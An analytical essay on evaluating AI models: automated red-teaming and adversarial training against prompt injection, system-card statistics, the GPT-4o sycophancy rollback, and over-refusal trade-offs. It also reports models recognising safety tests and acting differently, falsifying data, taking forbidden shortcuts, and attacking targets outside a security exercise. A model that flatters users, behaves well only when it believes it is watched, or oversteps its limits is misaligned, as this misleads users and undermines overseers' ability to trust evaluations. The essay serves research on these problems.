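In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind tested defences for its Gemini models, first against fixed attacks and then against attackers that adapted to the defence. It also fine-tuned Gemini on adversarial examples, tested Gemini 2.5 against adaptive attackers, and studied combining this training with other defences.

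OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuous version of this work. Atlas is a browser in which a model can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's automated attacker learns through reinforcement learning and tests draft attacks in a simulator, as GPT-Red later did. The simulator returns the target model's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. Seeing that reasoning helps the attacker search for attacks, but the finished attack is still text that an outsider could plant.

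When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, prioritizing attacks the current agent fails to resist. OpenAI can also feed in techniques it sees real attackers using, which self-play may never produce. One round of this produced a new version of the agent, which all Atlas users had received by December 2025. OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the update, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it helped.

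The defenders that trained alongside GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker model, earned reward for completing their original tasks as well as for resisting attacks, so they could not score well by ignoring everything they read. According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, the company finished training the attacker before using it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 therefore seems to have trained against an attacker that had stopped learning, which produced weaker defenders in the small-model experiments. OpenAI updates the attacker between releases rather than during training, and has used a stronger one for each production model since GPT-5.3.

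One way to handle a model that has become skilled at deception is not to release it, as OpenAI has done with GPT-Red. In a test on unfamiliar scenarios, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of them, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13 per cent. One class of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red worked more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

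OpenAI reports that this training didn't affect the model's ordinary capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests by default. The company tested for over-refusal but gives no figures.

### A smaller gain on someone else's test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained with a scaled-up version of the same approach. The table compares its attack success rates with GPT-5.6 Sol's. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses.

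| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, OpenAI's test, per attempt | about 0.05% | about 0.01% |
| Indirect injections, OpenAI's test, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Indirect injections, Gray Swan's test, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The success rate of indirect attacks fell by a factor of about 18 on OpenAI's test but only about three on Gray Swan's. The number of attempts probably doesn't explain the difference. If every attempt had the same chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1 and 0.6 per cent per attempt, which is only a 3.5-fold reduction.

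OpenAI's test and part of Astra's training both come from the GPT-Red programme. A larger gain on that test than on an outside one could therefore mean that Astra partly overfitted to its trainer, but this is only a suspicion because the two tests also cover different tasks. Gray Swan's attacks may understate the risk, because they date from April 2026 or earlier and couldn't adapt to Astra.

The jailbreak tests come closer to the design recommended for unfamiliar attackers. In the fixed test, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. However, the attackers had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so Astra's improvement looks larger than it would on a neutral set. A second test used held-out attackers that could adapt over several turns, and the defender succeeded only if it resisted every attempt within a given budget. Astra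 again did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence that its resistance carries over to unfamiliar attackers.

A user's chance of suffering a successful attack depends partly on how often attackers target the user and whether other safeguards stop them, so none of these percentages measures it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes part of this point.

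The figures also can't show how much of the improvement came from the automated attacker. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed the mix of pre-training data, the grading used in reinforcement learning and the robustness training, and Astra is more capable in general. A proper control would be a second Astra trained the same way but without the adversarial training. Companies rarely train a second model of that size for such a comparison, or at least rarely publish the result.

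In the card's one controlled comparison, OpenAI tested each model on simulated workplace tasks with and without a policy telling it when to ask the user for approval. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8 per cent of cases without the policy and 8.0 per cent with it. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. The written policy therefore cut Sol's failures by more than half without any retraining. Users get the policy by default, which narrows the gap between the two models from about 15 percentage points to 5.

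### How GPT-4o learned to agree

Developers also have no control group when something goes wrong. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update that made its GPT-4o model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a model update mainly to reward signals, rather than to training against an attacker that always won. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change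 had looked beneficial when tested alone.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 1 point, while users' approval favours the flattering reply by 2 points. If the main reward has weight w and approval has weight 1 − w, the honest reply's advantage is

w − 2(1 − w) = 3w − 2

Training favours the honest reply as long as w is above two thirds. If w starts at 0.80 and two changes would each lower it by 0.08, either change alone leaves it at 0.72, which is still high enough. Both together lower it to 0.64, and training then favours flattery.

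OpenAI calls its explanation of the sycophancy an early assessment, and it gives no results for versions trained with one of the changes removed. The approval signal is a plausible cause, but how much it contributed is unknown. OpenAI also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem because none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. The update did well on general tests of behaviour, and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, so it shared the bias of the signal OpenAI had just added to training. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched it.

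Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence was qualitative, to take hands-on testing more seriously, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to refine its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.

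While preparing the withdrawal, the developer had already introduced a new system prompt as an emergency fix. This is quick, but the earlier experiments showed that telling a model not to be sycophantic can make it disagree too much, which a launch test that counts only flattery wouldn't detect.

### Whether system cards report both faults

In the Astra card, OpenAI plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. So Astra's greater safety on ordinary requests doesn't come only from refusing more readily. The card has no similar comparison for prompt injection, such as a test of how often the model ignores a legitimate instruction in a document because it resembles an attack.

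Its chapters on model safety, robustness, health and alignment have no section on sycophancy either. They do include tests for emotional reliance and deception of users, which are related but separate problems. OpenAI may well test for sycophancy before a launch, as it said it would, but readers of the card can't check whether Astra's resistance to attackers came with more or less resistance to users who are simply wrong.

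Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The training experiments showed a larger version of the same trade-off.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests and resisted prompt injection about as well as Opus 5 or better on every test reported. However, it was more likely than earlier models to follow at least some kinds of malicious instructions. In tests of agent behaviour, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks most often of all the models tested, but refused malicious requests least often. The model seems to have a higher threshold for refusing, which would have appeared only as an improvement if the tests had measured helpfulness alone.

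Some of the refusals users meet don't come from the model itself. Classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations, can block a harmless request that the model would have answered. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms from its classifiers. OpenAI ran its tests of refusals without the safeguards that surround the model in its products. A score for over-resistance that left out the classifiers would understate how often both companies' products refuse harmless requests.

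Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark is the closest thing to a shared test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result to date on it, and later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on the benchmark. But test conditions can differ between companies. OpenAI's figure for Astra comes from a particular set of 1,810 attacks, with 15 attempts and safeguards switched on, whereas Anthropic ran its agent tests of Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Ranking the companies would require one tester to use the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards for every model.

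### When the learner recognises the trainer

All of these tests assume that a model behaves in them as it would elsewhere, and the same assumption matters in training. A model might resist attacks only when it recognises that they are part of training. If it recognises every training attack, it earns as much reward as a model that resists all attacks, so the reward doesn't distinguish the two. If it fails to recognise one attack in five, it gives in to those and loses reward, so there is a failure for training to correct. Attackers that settle on a few familiar strategies may therefore be poor trainers for a second reason, because they are easy to recognise.

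Models now recognise many tests. When the safety group Apollo Research tested Astra, the model mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra did so in 50.6 per cent. On one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had little time.

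Other developers' models also recognise evaluations. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model realised it was taking a web-search test and decrypted the answers. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

It is less clear how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models, working as agents, handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better in them. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test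 was for.

Test situations are hard to match to real ones, so part of the gap could come from harder tests. The experiment that followed is better evidence because it changed only what the model was told. Telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the test's objective changed their results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective had opposite effects.

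*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that found the more familiar effect, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

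The two results may be compatible. The line added in the second experiment disclosed the test but also hinted at its purpose, and purpose was what affected Hsu and Arnesen's models. Fable 5.2 may also differ from the six models they studied.

Anthropic has looked for test awareness in the model's internals instead of relying on what the model writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much, which readers need to know to adjust the test results.

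Believing that a situation is fake can also make a model less careful. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment. When the rules didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, compared with 2 of 500 when the rules were more explicit. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that it was in a simulation, and it was sometimes right. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, the result is weak evidence of how it would treat real systems. But the institute notes that in past incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

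One remedy is to build tests from real work. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers take past conversations, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI tested Astra this way on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations, so the replayed tasks were not fully convincing as real work.

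Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being evaluated. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but leaving out those tasks removes only the awareness that models put into words. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of being evaluated without saying so, and Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

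Most of this evidence is about tests, so it bears only indirectly on trainers. But OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored increased slightly during training, by an amount that varied with the material. This shows that the learner sometimes thinks about the trainer, but not that its resistance depends on recognising one. A developer could test for that by training two copies of a model on the same attacks, with an obvious sign of a drill in only one copy's training, then giving both unmarked attacks and unmarked harmless requests. If the copy trained with the sign resisted less, it had learned to use the sign to decide when to resist.
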